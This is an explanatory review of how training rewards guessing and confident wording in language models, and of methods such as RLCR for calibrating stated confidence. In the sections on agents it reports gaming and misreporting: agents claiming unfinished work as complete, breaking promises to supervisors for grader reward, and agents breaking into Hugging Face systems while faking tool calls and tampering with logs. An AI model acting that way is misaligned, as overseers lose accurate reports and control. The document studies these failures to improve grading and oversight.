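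In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied how often people question AI answers in real conversations. They used a language model to classify 489,283 exchanges from two public collections. In the 368,644 exchanges where a user responded to a checkable claim or recommendation, the user asked for support or disputed the answer 28.7% of the time. Users did this slightly more often when the answer was hedged.

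Users who had just questioned an answer were 25.5 percentage points more likely to question the next one, mostly because some conversations contain many more objections throughout. Within a single conversation, the estimated effect ranged from slightly below zero to about 8 points, depending on the method and the length of the conversation. Users therefore don't seem to become much more watchful after questioning an answer, though in some cases the AI may have given them a good reason to stop worrying. The records also leave out any checking that users did elsewhere. The answers gave users little to check, since 31.9% appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% included a web address.

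### How much freedom experienced users give agents

Usage data suggest that experienced users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, supervise it differently from new users. The Decoder reports that in an Anthropic study published in February 2026, new users let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions. The figure was above 40% for users with at least 750 sessions, according to a summary on jc-aiwiki, a personal wiki. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, especially during complex tasks, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*.

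This could be a sensible change from approving every step to watching for trouble, but it isn't clear evidence of growing trust. The default setting at the time required approval for each action, and *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (The Greek Courier repost, 2026) notes that some users may just have been adjusting the tool to their preferences. People who distrusted the agent may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session.

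People may approve requests without much scrutiny anyway. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of plans, and that scrutiny fell as sessions went on. Anthropic was arguing for automated screening, and a high approval rate is reasonable if most requests are harmless. The figures are from February, and automated screening has been the default for many users since August, so fewer people now make these approval decisions.

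Knowledge of the subject may matter as much as experience with the agent, because someone who can recognise a bad result doesn't have to wait for feedback. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. An instruction from a novice typically led to about five actions by the agent, compared with 12 for an expert. Novices reached verified success, such as passing tests, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users with at least intermediate knowledge.

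So the people who gave the agent more freedom also got better results from it. But Claude rated each user's expertise from the conversation, partly by whether the user tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct the user. A session that went well could have made the user look more expert, which would exaggerate the link between expertise and success.

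## Does training reward models for sounding confident?

Right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing over answering "I don't know," because only a guess can earn credit. There is also evidence that human raters prefer confident answers and that some agents learn to make their work look successful. It is less certain how much these pressures contribute to the overconfidence and false reports of current models.

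Developers train a language model in two stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection. In *post-training*, developers turn it into an assistant, often by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader may be a person, another model, or a program that checks answers against an answer key.

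### Guessing under right-or-wrong grading

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that both stages of training contribute to *hallucinations*, plausible but false statements. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it has never seen. The number of birthdays that appear exactly once in the training text gives an estimate of how many don't appear at all. Kalai and colleagues use this to prove, under simplifying assumptions, that if 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong right after pretraining. A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know" to everything, but pretraining rewards it for matching its training text, which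 mostly states facts.

Post-training could teach a model to withhold answers it is unsure of, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models discourages this. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a model with a 10% chance of being right can expect 0.1 points from guessing and none from abstaining. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use this kind of grading. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to rate answers from 1 to 10, and that model may still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer with some invented details.

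This argument explains guessing better than it explains a confident tone. If the grader checks only the date, "14 March, but I'm only 10% sure" earns the same as "14 March". Right-or-wrong grading then doesn't reward the model for stating high confidence or for stating accurate confidence. It penalizes hedging only if the grader treats a hedged answer as no answer.

### A threshold and a penalty for errors

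Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*. A right answer still earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0, but a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model with probability *p* of being right can then expect

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

points from answering, which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (Kalai and colleagues print it as 2, but their formula gives 3.)

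| Chance of being right | Expected score, no penalty | Expected score, *t* = 0.5 (penalty 1) | Expected score, *t* = 0.75 (penalty 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 |

The American SAT used to penalize wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose doing the same for models, with two conditions. Each question should state the confidence threshold for answering, because a model can't determine how cautious to be without information about the penalty. And the penalties should go into the benchmarks that developers already compete on, since a few extra hallucination tests won't outweigh all the others that reward guessing.

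OpenAI's results for two of its reasoning models show how much the size of the penalty for wrong answers can matter. OpenAI's system card for o3 reports that the model got 59% of the questions right on PersonQA, a set of questions about people, and hallucinated on 33%. The older o1 got 47% right and hallucinated on 16%. If these are shares of the full set of questions, o1 left 37% unanswered and o3 only 8%. Right-or-wrong grading puts o3 ahead by 12 points. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, o1 would lead by 31 to 26. With a penalty of 3, it would lead by −1 to −40.

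Both models might have answered fewer questions if they had been told about a penalty. OpenAI notes that o3 makes more claims overall, both right and wrong, and says the cause needs more research. We would expect these figures if training had rewarded guessing, but they don't show that it did.

Some newer tests do penalise errors. AA-Omniscience, which came out two months after the paper, has a penalty equivalent to a threshold of 0.5. But it is a separate test of factual knowledge, so it doesn't change the incentives in the nine benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues wanted to reform. Humanity's Last Exam, one of the nine, publishes a calibration error next to each model's accuracy, which exposes overconfidence but doesn't deduct points for it.

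Some researchers doubt that any scoring rule could eliminate hallucinations. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues (2024) that every language model must depart from the truth on some inputs. Kalai and colleagues reply that a system could answer a fixed list of questions from a database, say "I don't know" to everything else, and never state a falsehood. Both claims can be true if Xu and colleagues count "I don't know" as a departure from the truth. For a user, though, "I don't know" is far less harmful than an invented date.

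A more practical limitation is that the proposal sorts responses into right, wrong and "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that this ignores how serious an error is and how uncertain the model is. A biography with one wrong date would count as wrong, just like one that is mostly invented.

### From benchmarks to training rewards

A benchmark measures a finished model, so it can affect training only indirectly, through developers who want a high score. But a very common form of reinforcement learning applies the same scoring rule directly during training. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes its standard reward as 1 if the answer matches the key and 0 if it doesn't, and notes that this encourages models to guess when they are uncertain.

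The same reward encourages a model to settle on one answer. Puri and colleagues give the example of a patient with a fever and pain in the lower right abdomen, who might have appendicitis or a kidney stone. If the chances are 60% and 40%, a model that always answers "appendicitis" scores 0.6 on average, whereas one that gives each answer as often as it is true scores 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. Training therefore favours the model that never mentions the kidney stone. Repeating the question to measure that model's confidence would show 100% agreement on an answer with a 60% chance of being right.

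Developers can reward accurate confidence as well as right answers, which the next section takes up.

### What human raters prefer

Many tasks have no answer key. For these, developers often ask people to compare pairs of answers and train a *reward model* to predict which one people will prefer. Developers then use its predictions as the score in reinforcement learning. If the raters prefer confident wording, the reward model can learn this preference, and the assistant can then learn it during training.

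Two papers from 2024 found signs that training rewards models for sounding confident. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou et al.) found that the people whose choices made up preference datasets were biased against text that expressed uncertainty. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng et al.) found that reward models favoured answers with high stated confidence, whatever their quality. Smyth and colleagues also cite Hosking and colleagues (2024), who found that an assertive style made answers seem more factual without making them so, and Wen and colleagues (2025), who found that training on human feedback can make models more convincing without making them correct more often.

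*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the stronger claim that an unsure model gets more reward for inventing a plausible answer than for admitting ignorance. This is likely when raters can't tell that the answer is invented, but a rater who knows the right answer has good reason to prefer the admission. These findings also come from earlier models, and developers may since have changed their instructions to raters or corrected their reward models.

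Raters who are short of time are much like the participants in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, who believed answers more when they sounded sure. But careful raters can also end up rewarding confidence. Suppose a model gets 60% of a certain type of question right and writes each answer in two versions, one plain and one hedged. The raters check every answer and choose the plain version if it is right and the hedged version if it is wrong, so they choose the plain version 60% of the time. A reward model that can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones will learn to score the plain version higher, and training will tend to remove the hedges from all the answers, including the 40% that are wrong.

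This happens because each comparison records only which version the rater chose, not how much harm a confident error would do. In effect, training rewards the model for dropping the hedge once it is right more than 50% of the time. If a confident error does three times as much harm as a confident right answer does good, the model should keep the hedge until it is right 75% of the time.

### Apparent success in agent tasks

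An agent's work on a long job is harder to grade than a single answer, and the agent's own report may strongly influence the grade. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt argues that current agents show *apparent-success-seeking*, a general tendency to make their work look successful, possibly at the expense of other goals. He suspects the main cause is poor grading of hard-to-check tasks during training.

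Greenblatt bases this mostly on his own use of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. In one case, he asked Opus 4.5 to change how a program handles tasks that run at the same time. The agent wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they tested hadn't changed. In its report, the agent called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had made the change he requested, the agent said it hadn't.

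The agent's quick admission suggests that it had the relevant information when it wrote the report, though the question may have led it to look again. Greenblatt attributes such behaviour to a jumble of habits that scored well in training, rather than a deliberate plan to deceive. For example, agents tended to skip the parts of a job where a failure would be most obvious, and he guesses that training had rewarded them for skipping those parts without saying so.

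Greenblatt says this explanation is speculative. He often gives agents unusually difficult jobs, and he can't always tell whether an agent is being misleading or lacks skill. Some agents also stopped early as they neared the limit on how much text they could process at once. If hitting that limit counted as failure in training, agents might have learned to stop early, but that wouldn't explain why they reported the job as complete. In April 2026, Greenblatt estimated about a 70% chance that these problems would be greatly reduced within a year.

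### What the model expects the grader to reward

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tested whether a model's honesty depends on what it expects its grader to reward. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, used copies of o3 saved early and late in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training.

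If a grader rewards honesty, a model that aims to be honest and a model that aims for a high score will behave alike. To tell them apart, the researchers trained copies of the model on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. In the documents for some copies, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while company leaders insisted on honesty. For the other copies, the grader rewarded honesty, while the leaders wanted the task finished by any means. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could complete a coding task only by breaking that promise.

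| Copy of o3 | Broke promise, grader rewards completion | Broke promise, grader rewards honesty | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 |

A second test, in which the model could falsify figures in regulatory reports, showed the same pattern. Further experiments suggest that the late copy had not simply absorbed the documents better. The models sided with the grader more often as training went on when the documents described conflicting preferences about coding style, but their choices between users, company leaders and European law changed much less.

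The late copy broke promises about as often before reading any of the documents, so the result doesn't mean that it started because it learned that breaking them would be rewarded. Learning that the grader rewards honesty did change its behaviour. This is encouraging because it suggests that rewarding honesty can work, but a model that is honest only when it expects a reward may stop being honest when it thinks nobody is grading it.

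These rates come from experimental copies, so they don't apply to the o3 that OpenAI released. Højmark and colleagues show that the model became more responsive to what it thought the grader wanted, but not that o3's real graders rewarded false reports.

OpenAI's explanation of o3's behaviour supplies that missing step. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI believes o3 made false claims about what it had done because the graders in its training gave high scores to attempts that looked successful. The company can examine its graders and training records, so its account deserves some weight, although outsiders can't easily verify it. OpenAI says it reduced the problem by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. Yet the later GPT-5.6 models falsely claimed a complete review in 48.4% of their incomplete runs on OverclaimBench, and either did that or failed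 to mention the gap in 93.6%. The new training may have reduced false claims about impossible tasks without much reducing those about tasks that are possible but tedious.

Smyth and colleagues suggest two explanations for overclaiming on OverclaimBench but did not test either. The graders may have been unable to distinguish finished work from a convincing claim to have finished it, in which case developers need graders that check the work. Alternatively, the training tasks may have been so easy that agents always did the work they reported, so training never taught them to care about the work rather than the claim. In that case, better graders won't help until the training tasks include some that agents are tempted to leave unfinished.

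### When graders believe the report

A grader might give 1 point to a review that seems complete and 0.4 to one that admits a gap. If the grader never checks the report against the log, an agent that skips files but claims to have read them all gets 1 point, the same as an agent that reads every file. Training then reinforces the claim and gives the agent no reason to read the files. Reinforcement learning often gives a single score for a whole job, so a high score can reinforce a false sentence in the report even if the grader ignored that sentence.

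Checking some reports changes the incentive. If the grader checks a share *c* of them and gives 0 to any false claim it finds, a false claim scores 1 − *c* on average, so admitting the gap scores higher only if the grader checks more than 60% of reports. If the grader gives −3 instead of 0, the average falls to 1 − 4*c*, and checking just over 15% is enough.

Adding a second model as a reviewer won't help much if it relies on the agent's report. Greenblatt found that misleading write-ups often persuaded AI reviewers, occasionally even when he had told them to look for the exact kind of cheating involved. Runs that cheated accomplished less but looked better, so training agents on reviewers' scores could reward cheating.

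A grader that reads the log has better evidence, as long as the agent can't alter the log. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's investigation of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents, trying to game a test of their hacking ability, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some of the agents expected the scorer to inspect their logs and experimented with ways to tamper with them. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

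## Can training make stated confidence match performance?

Developers can train a model to state more accurate confidence by deducting points when the stated number differs from the outcome. In experiments with small models, this removed most of the overconfidence on the kinds of questions they were trained on. It removed less on other subjects, where the models were often still poor at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

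### A reward for accurate confidence

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) introduced reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), which adds a confidence penalty to right-or-wrong grading. The model gives an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. It earns 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between *q* and that score. A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − *q*)², and a wrong one earns −*q*².

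If the answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is

*p* × [1 − (1 − *q*)²] − (1 − *p*) × *q*² = 2*pq* − *q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The squared term (*q* − *p*)² is never negative, so the expected reward is highest when *q* equals *p*, where it is *p*² points. With a 60% chance of being right, the model earns an average of 0.36 points if it states 60%, 0.27 if it states 90% and 0.20 if it states 100%. Because *p*² rises with *p*, an answer that is more likely to be right always earns more on average when *q* equals *p*. An answer with a 60% chance of being right then earns an average of 0.36 points, while one with a 30% chance earns 0.09.

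The difference must be squared because a penalty equal to the distance between *q* and the outcome would train the model to exaggerate its confidence. Under that penalty, a model with a 60% chance of being right would lose 0.48 points on average by stating 60%, but only 0.40 by stating 100%.

The point for a right answer is also necessary. Without it, the answer honestly stated at 60% confidence would lose 0.24 points on average, while an answer certain to be wrong, stated at 0% confidence, would lose nothing.

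Some proper scoring rules fail when combined with a 1-point bonus for a right answer. Under logarithmic loss, a right answer stated with confidence *q* would earn 1 + ln *q*, and a wrong one ln(1 − *q*). Stating the true probability *p* is still best for any given answer, but the model can gain by choosing a deliberately wrong answer. At *p* = 0.5 its expected reward is 0.5 + ln 0.5, or about −0.19, while an answer certain to be wrong, stated at 0%, earns ln 1 = 0.

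Damani and colleagues prove a general condition for avoiding this. A likelier answer earns the bonus more often, but it also incurs the penalty for right answers more often and the penalty for wrong ones less often. The bonus must therefore be at least as large as the penalty for a right answer minus the penalty for a wrong one, at every level of confidence *q*. With squared penalties, this difference is (1 − *q*)² − *q*² = 1 − 2*q*, which is never more than 1. With logarithmic loss, it is ln((1 − *q*)/*q*), which grows without limit as *q* approaches 0, so no bonus is large enough.

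The RLCR reward is a weighted average of scores from the exams with confidence thresholds that Kalai and colleagues propose. Each answer is graded under their rule at every threshold *t* from 0 to 1, and it counts as "I don't know" wherever its stated confidence is below *t*. Averaging these scores with weights of 2(1 − *t*) gives exactly the RLCR reward. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that any positively weighted average of the scores rewards both accurate confidence and the best available answer.

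### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the training questions, so the model often lacked information it needed. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

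| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other accuracy | Other ECE | Other AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, with a second model to estimate confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

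After training that rewarded only whether its answers were right or wrong, the model scored as it would have if it had stated 100% confidence every time. Its calibration error equalled its error rate, 37% on HotpotQA and 46% elsewhere, and its confidence didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones at all. On HotpotQA it was still better calibrated than before training, but only because it got more questions right.

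Unlike the right-or-wrong model, the RLCR model had practised stating its confidence and had learned to write an analysis of its uncertainty first. To separate these effects, the researchers asked the right-or-wrong model for the same analysis. Its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's error was 0.09 even without the analysis, so most of the improvement came from the reward. Skipping the analysis also cut the average response from 249 tokens to 113.

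Much of what the model learned was to be less confident overall. Its Brier score on HotpotQA was 0.21, compared with 0.37 after right-or-wrong training. A model with the same accuracy that stated 62% confidence every time would have scored 0.235.

RLCR also left some contradictions in the model's stated confidence. If a model gives different answers to the same question on different attempts, and only one can be right, its confidence in them should add up to no more than 100%. The totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA but often higher on unfamiliar datasets.

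### When a wrong answer pays better

Tan and colleagues tested whether models learn to answer wrongly when doing so earns more reward, which they call *confidence reward hacking*. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B with several rewards on HotpotQA questions from which they had removed some of the sources. One reward doubled RLCR's squared penalty, so an answer that is certain to be wrong scores higher on average than an attempt with less than a 50% chance of being right. With logarithmic loss and a 1-point bonus for correct answers, the cut-off is about 65%.

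| Reward | When a surely wrong answer pays | Accuracy on easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | Never | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | Never | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Doubled squared penalty | Below 50% | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Logarithmic loss | Below 65% | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

As the theory predicts, the model gave up more often with the higher cut-off, and proportionally more often on harder questions. Sometimes it answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. That self-report is perfectly calibrated, but the model could have answered many of those questions correctly.

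The theory is worse at predicting when hacking will occur. On one set of mathematics problems, both flawed rewards reduced accuracy to almost zero. On another, the model normally got 32% of the hard problems right, so giving up would have increased its reward, yet accuracy fell only to 27% with logarithmic loss and hardly at all with the doubled penalty. A hybrid of the squared and logarithmic penalties, which should have been safe, reduced accuracy on easy problems in the first set from 53% to 33%. The models had at most about 4 billion parameters, and larger ones might learn these strategies more or less readily.

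Developers can often avoid hacking by making the penalty smaller. When Tan and colleagues cut the logarithmic penalty to about a fifth of its original size, accuracy stayed close to its normal level.

Developers can also choose which errors to penalise more. Under RLCR, stating a confidence 20 percentage points too high lowers the reward by 0.04 on average, the same as stating one 20 points too low. Other rewards penalise one of these errors more heavily, while still giving the highest average reward for stating the true probability. Tan and colleagues found that models tended to err in the direction that was penalised less. A developer of coding agents might therefore penalise overconfidence more heavily, since a broken patch wastes more of the programmer's time than an unnecessary check.

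### Numbers that training never tests

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce outputs that the model produces, and models rarely state low confidence. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled answers to mathematics problems from three small models. Each model stated less than 50% confidence in fewer than 5% of its responses.

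Suppose a model has a 40% chance of solving a problem, but states 95% confidence in 99 out of 100 attempts and 40% in the other. Damani and colleagues scored 32 attempts per question. With that many attempts, there is a 72% chance that none states 40%, in which case training provides no evidence that the lower number would score better.

Wang and colleagues found that RLCR improved Qwen3-8B's calibration during training but not its AUROC. In testing, however, its average AUROC on eight sets of mathematics problems rose from 0.72 before training to 0.82 afterwards. There is clearer evidence that the model's confidence responded too little to difficulty. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on one set of problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

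Their remedy, CalibSFT, teaches the model to use the whole range of confidence before reinforcement learning begins. The model attempts each problem 50 times. If it succeeds 30 times, or 60% of the time, each right answer gets a target confidence of 80%, halfway between 60% and 100%, and each wrong answer gets 30%, halfway between 60% and 0%. The average target is still 60%, but right answers have higher targets than wrong ones. The model then trains on equal numbers of examples at each target, and learns the reasoning only from the right answers. Starting with CalibSFT improved average calibration and discrimination for all five reinforcement learning methods that Wang and colleagues tried.

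*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports the same clustering on coding problems, where right and wrong answers shared a few confidence values even after RLCR. It argues that changing the reward can't fix this as long as the model writes its confidence as text, and proposes computing the confidence in a form that training can adjust directly.

*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) keeps the written number but adds a second one, the model's confidence in its reasoning. When the answer is right, the model loses points if the two numbers differ. When the answer is wrong, the model loses points for being confident in its reasoning.

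These extra penalties reward understating confidence. If each has a weight of 1, a model with a 60% chance of being right does best by stating about 48%. Some of RL-ARC's benefit may therefore come from lowering stated confidence on every answer, which helps models that are still overconfident. With Qwen2.5-7B on unfamiliar subjects, RL-ARC had a calibration error of 0.16, compared with 0.20 for RLCR, but AUROC was 0.54 with both methods. With Qwen3-8B, RL-ARC also had the higher AUROC (0.69 against 0.66), so the second number may carry some useful information.

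### A number at the end or a warning on the way

A confidence score at the end of an answer can't show which step was doubtful. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained models either to give a final score or to write an "uncertain" marker during their reasoning.

The reward used for the score is algebraically the same as RLCR's. Calibration error on factual questions fell from 0.38 to 0.05, while accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%. The Brier score was 0.166, below the 0.230 that a constant score of 35.8% would have given, so the individual scores helped distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

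In the scoring for the marker, a right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer lost 2 points without it and scored 0 with it. A model with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of 7*p* − 2 without the marker and 3.5*p* with it. Using the marker gives a higher expected score when *p* is below about 57%. The reader therefore learns much less about the final answer from the marker than from an accurate percentage, but the marker appears while there is still time to look something up.

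After training, 58.7% of wrong answers came with a marker, up from 38.0%. Accuracy across six datasets also rose, from 17.7% to 28.5%, but probably not because the model had gained knowledge. The share of responses that included the required answer line rose from 58.9% to 99.9%. If responses without that line all counted as wrong, accuracy among the rest was about 30% before training and 29% after.

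Guo and colleagues tested the score and the marker in different evaluations, so their results don't show which is better at revealing errors. A coding agent could use both, adding a marker when it guesses the name of a setting and giving a score for the finished patch.

### Training the wording

Developers can also train a model to hedge in words, most simply by replacing the percentages in RLCR with labels. Three labels can't express small differences in confidence, and when Wang and colleagues tried "low", "medium" and "high", the AUROC on mathematics was 0.74, compared with 0.82 for percentages.

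In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) trained a model to use ordinary hedges that match how consistently it answers. They sampled ten of its answers to each of 5,654 factual questions and compared each answer with the other nine. An answer that six of the nine didn't contradict had a consistency of 67%, and another model rewrote it to include "likely". They then trained the original model on the rewritten answers. They chose the hedges using studies of the probabilities people attach to them, which should reduce the kind of mismatch that Duan and colleagues found in GPT-4o.

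The researchers measured *faithfulness*, or how closely the certainty of the wording matches the consistency of the answers. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and 0.5 means the two are unrelated. OLMo2 13B scored 0.52 before training, 0.58 when it was simply asked to express uncertainty, and 0.78 after training. The improvement carried over to two other sets of factual questions. Accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points.

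Developers can use this method on questions that have no answer key. But if all ten answers name the same wrong film director, the method will train the model to state that answer with certainty.

Some of the resulting sentences are also confusing. When asked who directed a film, the trained model replied, "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us." Bryan Elsley was the model's best guess, but a reader could easily take the sentence as a denial.

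*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that edits a model's answers without changing the model. The system estimates how confident an answer sounds and corrects that estimate using a record of right and wrong answers. It then looks up hedges that express the corrected confidence and has a language model rewrite the answer with them. This improved calibration by up to 58% on the kinds of question the researchers had used to fit the correction. However, language models judged how confident each hedge sounds, and people may read the hedges differently.

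### Unfamiliar subjects

Training on one subject often improves calibration on others, but it improves discrimination much less. The table shows results for models before and after training on mathematics. Damani and colleagues tested RLCR on Qwen2.5-7B, Wang and colleagues tested it on Qwen3-8B with and without CalibSFT, and Lee and Lee tested RL-ARC on both models. The test questions differed between studies, so small differences between the rows mean little.

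| Method and model | ECE, mathematics | ECE, other subjects | AUROC, mathematics | AUROC, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.39 → 0.10 | 0.45 → 0.25 | 0.56 → 0.67 | 0.53 → 0.60 |
| RLCR, Qwen3-8B | 0.34 → 0.14 | 0.47 → 0.31 | 0.72 → 0.82 | 0.66 → 0.69 |
| CalibSFT and RLCR, Qwen3-8B | 0.34 → 0.09 | 0.47 → 0.18 | 0.72 → 0.86 | 0.66 → 0.71 |
| RL-ARC, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.54 → 0.18 | 0.49 → 0.16 | 0.58 → 0.60 | 0.53 → 0.54 |
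| RL-ARC, Qwen3-8B | 0.42 → 0.15 | 0.34 → 0.17 | 0.51 → 0.83 | 0.65 → 0.69 |

On other subjects, calibration error fell by one-third to two-thirds, while AUROC rose by at most 0.07. As with the bug-hunting reviews of GPT's patches, much of the calibration gain may come from lower confidence on all answers.

The training material may matter. When Damani and colleagues trained the same Qwen2.5-7B model on HotpotQA instead of mathematics, its AUROC on other datasets rose from 0.54 to 0.68. Perhaps the missing paragraphs taught it to notice when it lacked information, but the researchers didn't test this. They suggest that reasoning about uncertainty helps, and their results partly support this, since calibration error on the other datasets rose from 0.21 to 0.26 when the model skipped its analysis.

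Other researchers have also had trouble with unfamiliar subjects. *CALIBER* trained models on mathematics to state their confidence before and after reasoning. This improved calibration on science and trivia questions relative to most other methods, but some errors remained. Some competing methods were slightly better at identifying wrong answers but produced worse calibration.

A model may not have one general sense of its own reliability that training could bring out. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* found that probes fitted to one domain (factual recall, logic or mathematics) didn't reliably improve calibration on the other two. This is evidence about probes, though, and a model that reasons about its uncertainty might combine information that a simple probe misses.

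*Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) reports that a separate confidence model, trained on mathematics alongside the main model, stayed well calibrated on factual questions. The confidence model learned from the main model's attempts at different stages of its training, which may have exposed it to a wider range of mistakes. It also worked on versions of the main model trained in other ways, but less well when the models' internal states differed more.

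Updating a model can cause similar problems. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) found that trained confidence estimates can depend on features of one saved version of a model. Training on several versions reduced the problem but didn't remove it. A developer who updates a model therefore needs to check its calibration again, even if users ask the same kinds of questions as before.

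### When the grader is wrong

RLCR trains a model to predict the grader's verdict, so its confidence can only be as accurate as the grading. Suppose an automatic grader rejects one in ten right answers and never accepts a wrong one. A model with an 80% chance of being right would then score best by stating 72% confidence. Damani and colleagues used only mathematics problems with numerical answers, partly because grading errors can make training unstable.

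A grader that accepts bad work is more dangerous. Suppose 35% of an agent's patches work, but 80% pass review because the agent's reports are convincing. RLCR would train the agent to state 80%, which is its chance of persuading the reviewer. The stated confidence would look calibrated in training, and the programmer would discover the error only when the patches failed.

Accurate grading is also much harder for long jobs. Damani and colleagues scored 640,000 attempts at HotpotQA questions, and a program could mark each one by comparing two short strings of text. To train forecasts of success on coding jobs in the same way, a developer would have to run a whole job for each attempt, then test the patch thoroughly enough to find its faults. The outcome of a plan or strategic advice may take months to appear, and even then people may disagree about whether the advice was right.

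## How should a deployment use and check a model's stated confidence?

A company should let a model's work skip review only when the expected loss from an error is smaller than the cost of a check. To calculate this, the company needs to know how often the model is right at each level of stated confidence. It can learn that only by checking a sample of the model's work on the company's own tasks, and it has to check again when the tasks or the model change.

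### When to skip a check

*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) lists the choices a deployed system has: answer, abstain, defer or escalate. Deferring means passing the task to a stronger model, and escalating means asking a person. When a coding agent answers, its patch goes in without review. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea of weighing errors against the downside of rejecting an answer to Chow (1970).

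Suppose an answer has probability *p* of being right, an uncaught error costs *L*, and a check costs *C* and always finds the error. Skipping the check costs (1 − *p*) × *L* on average, so it is the better choice when

(1 − *p*) × *L* < *C*, or equivalently *p* > 1 − *C*/*L*.

If an error costs $500 and a check costs $50, the company should check any answer with less than a 90% chance of being right (1 − 50/500). An answer with a 95% chance of being right has an expected loss of $25, so skipping the check is cheaper. But if the model's stated confidence is 95% and it is right only 70% of the time, skipping the check costs $150 on average, three times as much as checking.

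Real checks miss some errors, so they are worth paying for only on more doubtful answers than a perfect check would be. A reviewer who finds half of the errors saves only half of the expected loss, so the check is worth $50 only if the answer has less than an 80% chance of being right.

Passing a task to a stronger model pays when the expected gain in accuracy, multiplied by *L*, exceeds the extra cost. If the stronger model would be right 92% of the time instead of 85%, the gain is worth $35 per task, far more than most calls cost. However, the 92% must be its accuracy on tasks where the weaker model states low confidence, which is probably lower than its overall accuracy. There is no gain if both models fail on the same tasks.

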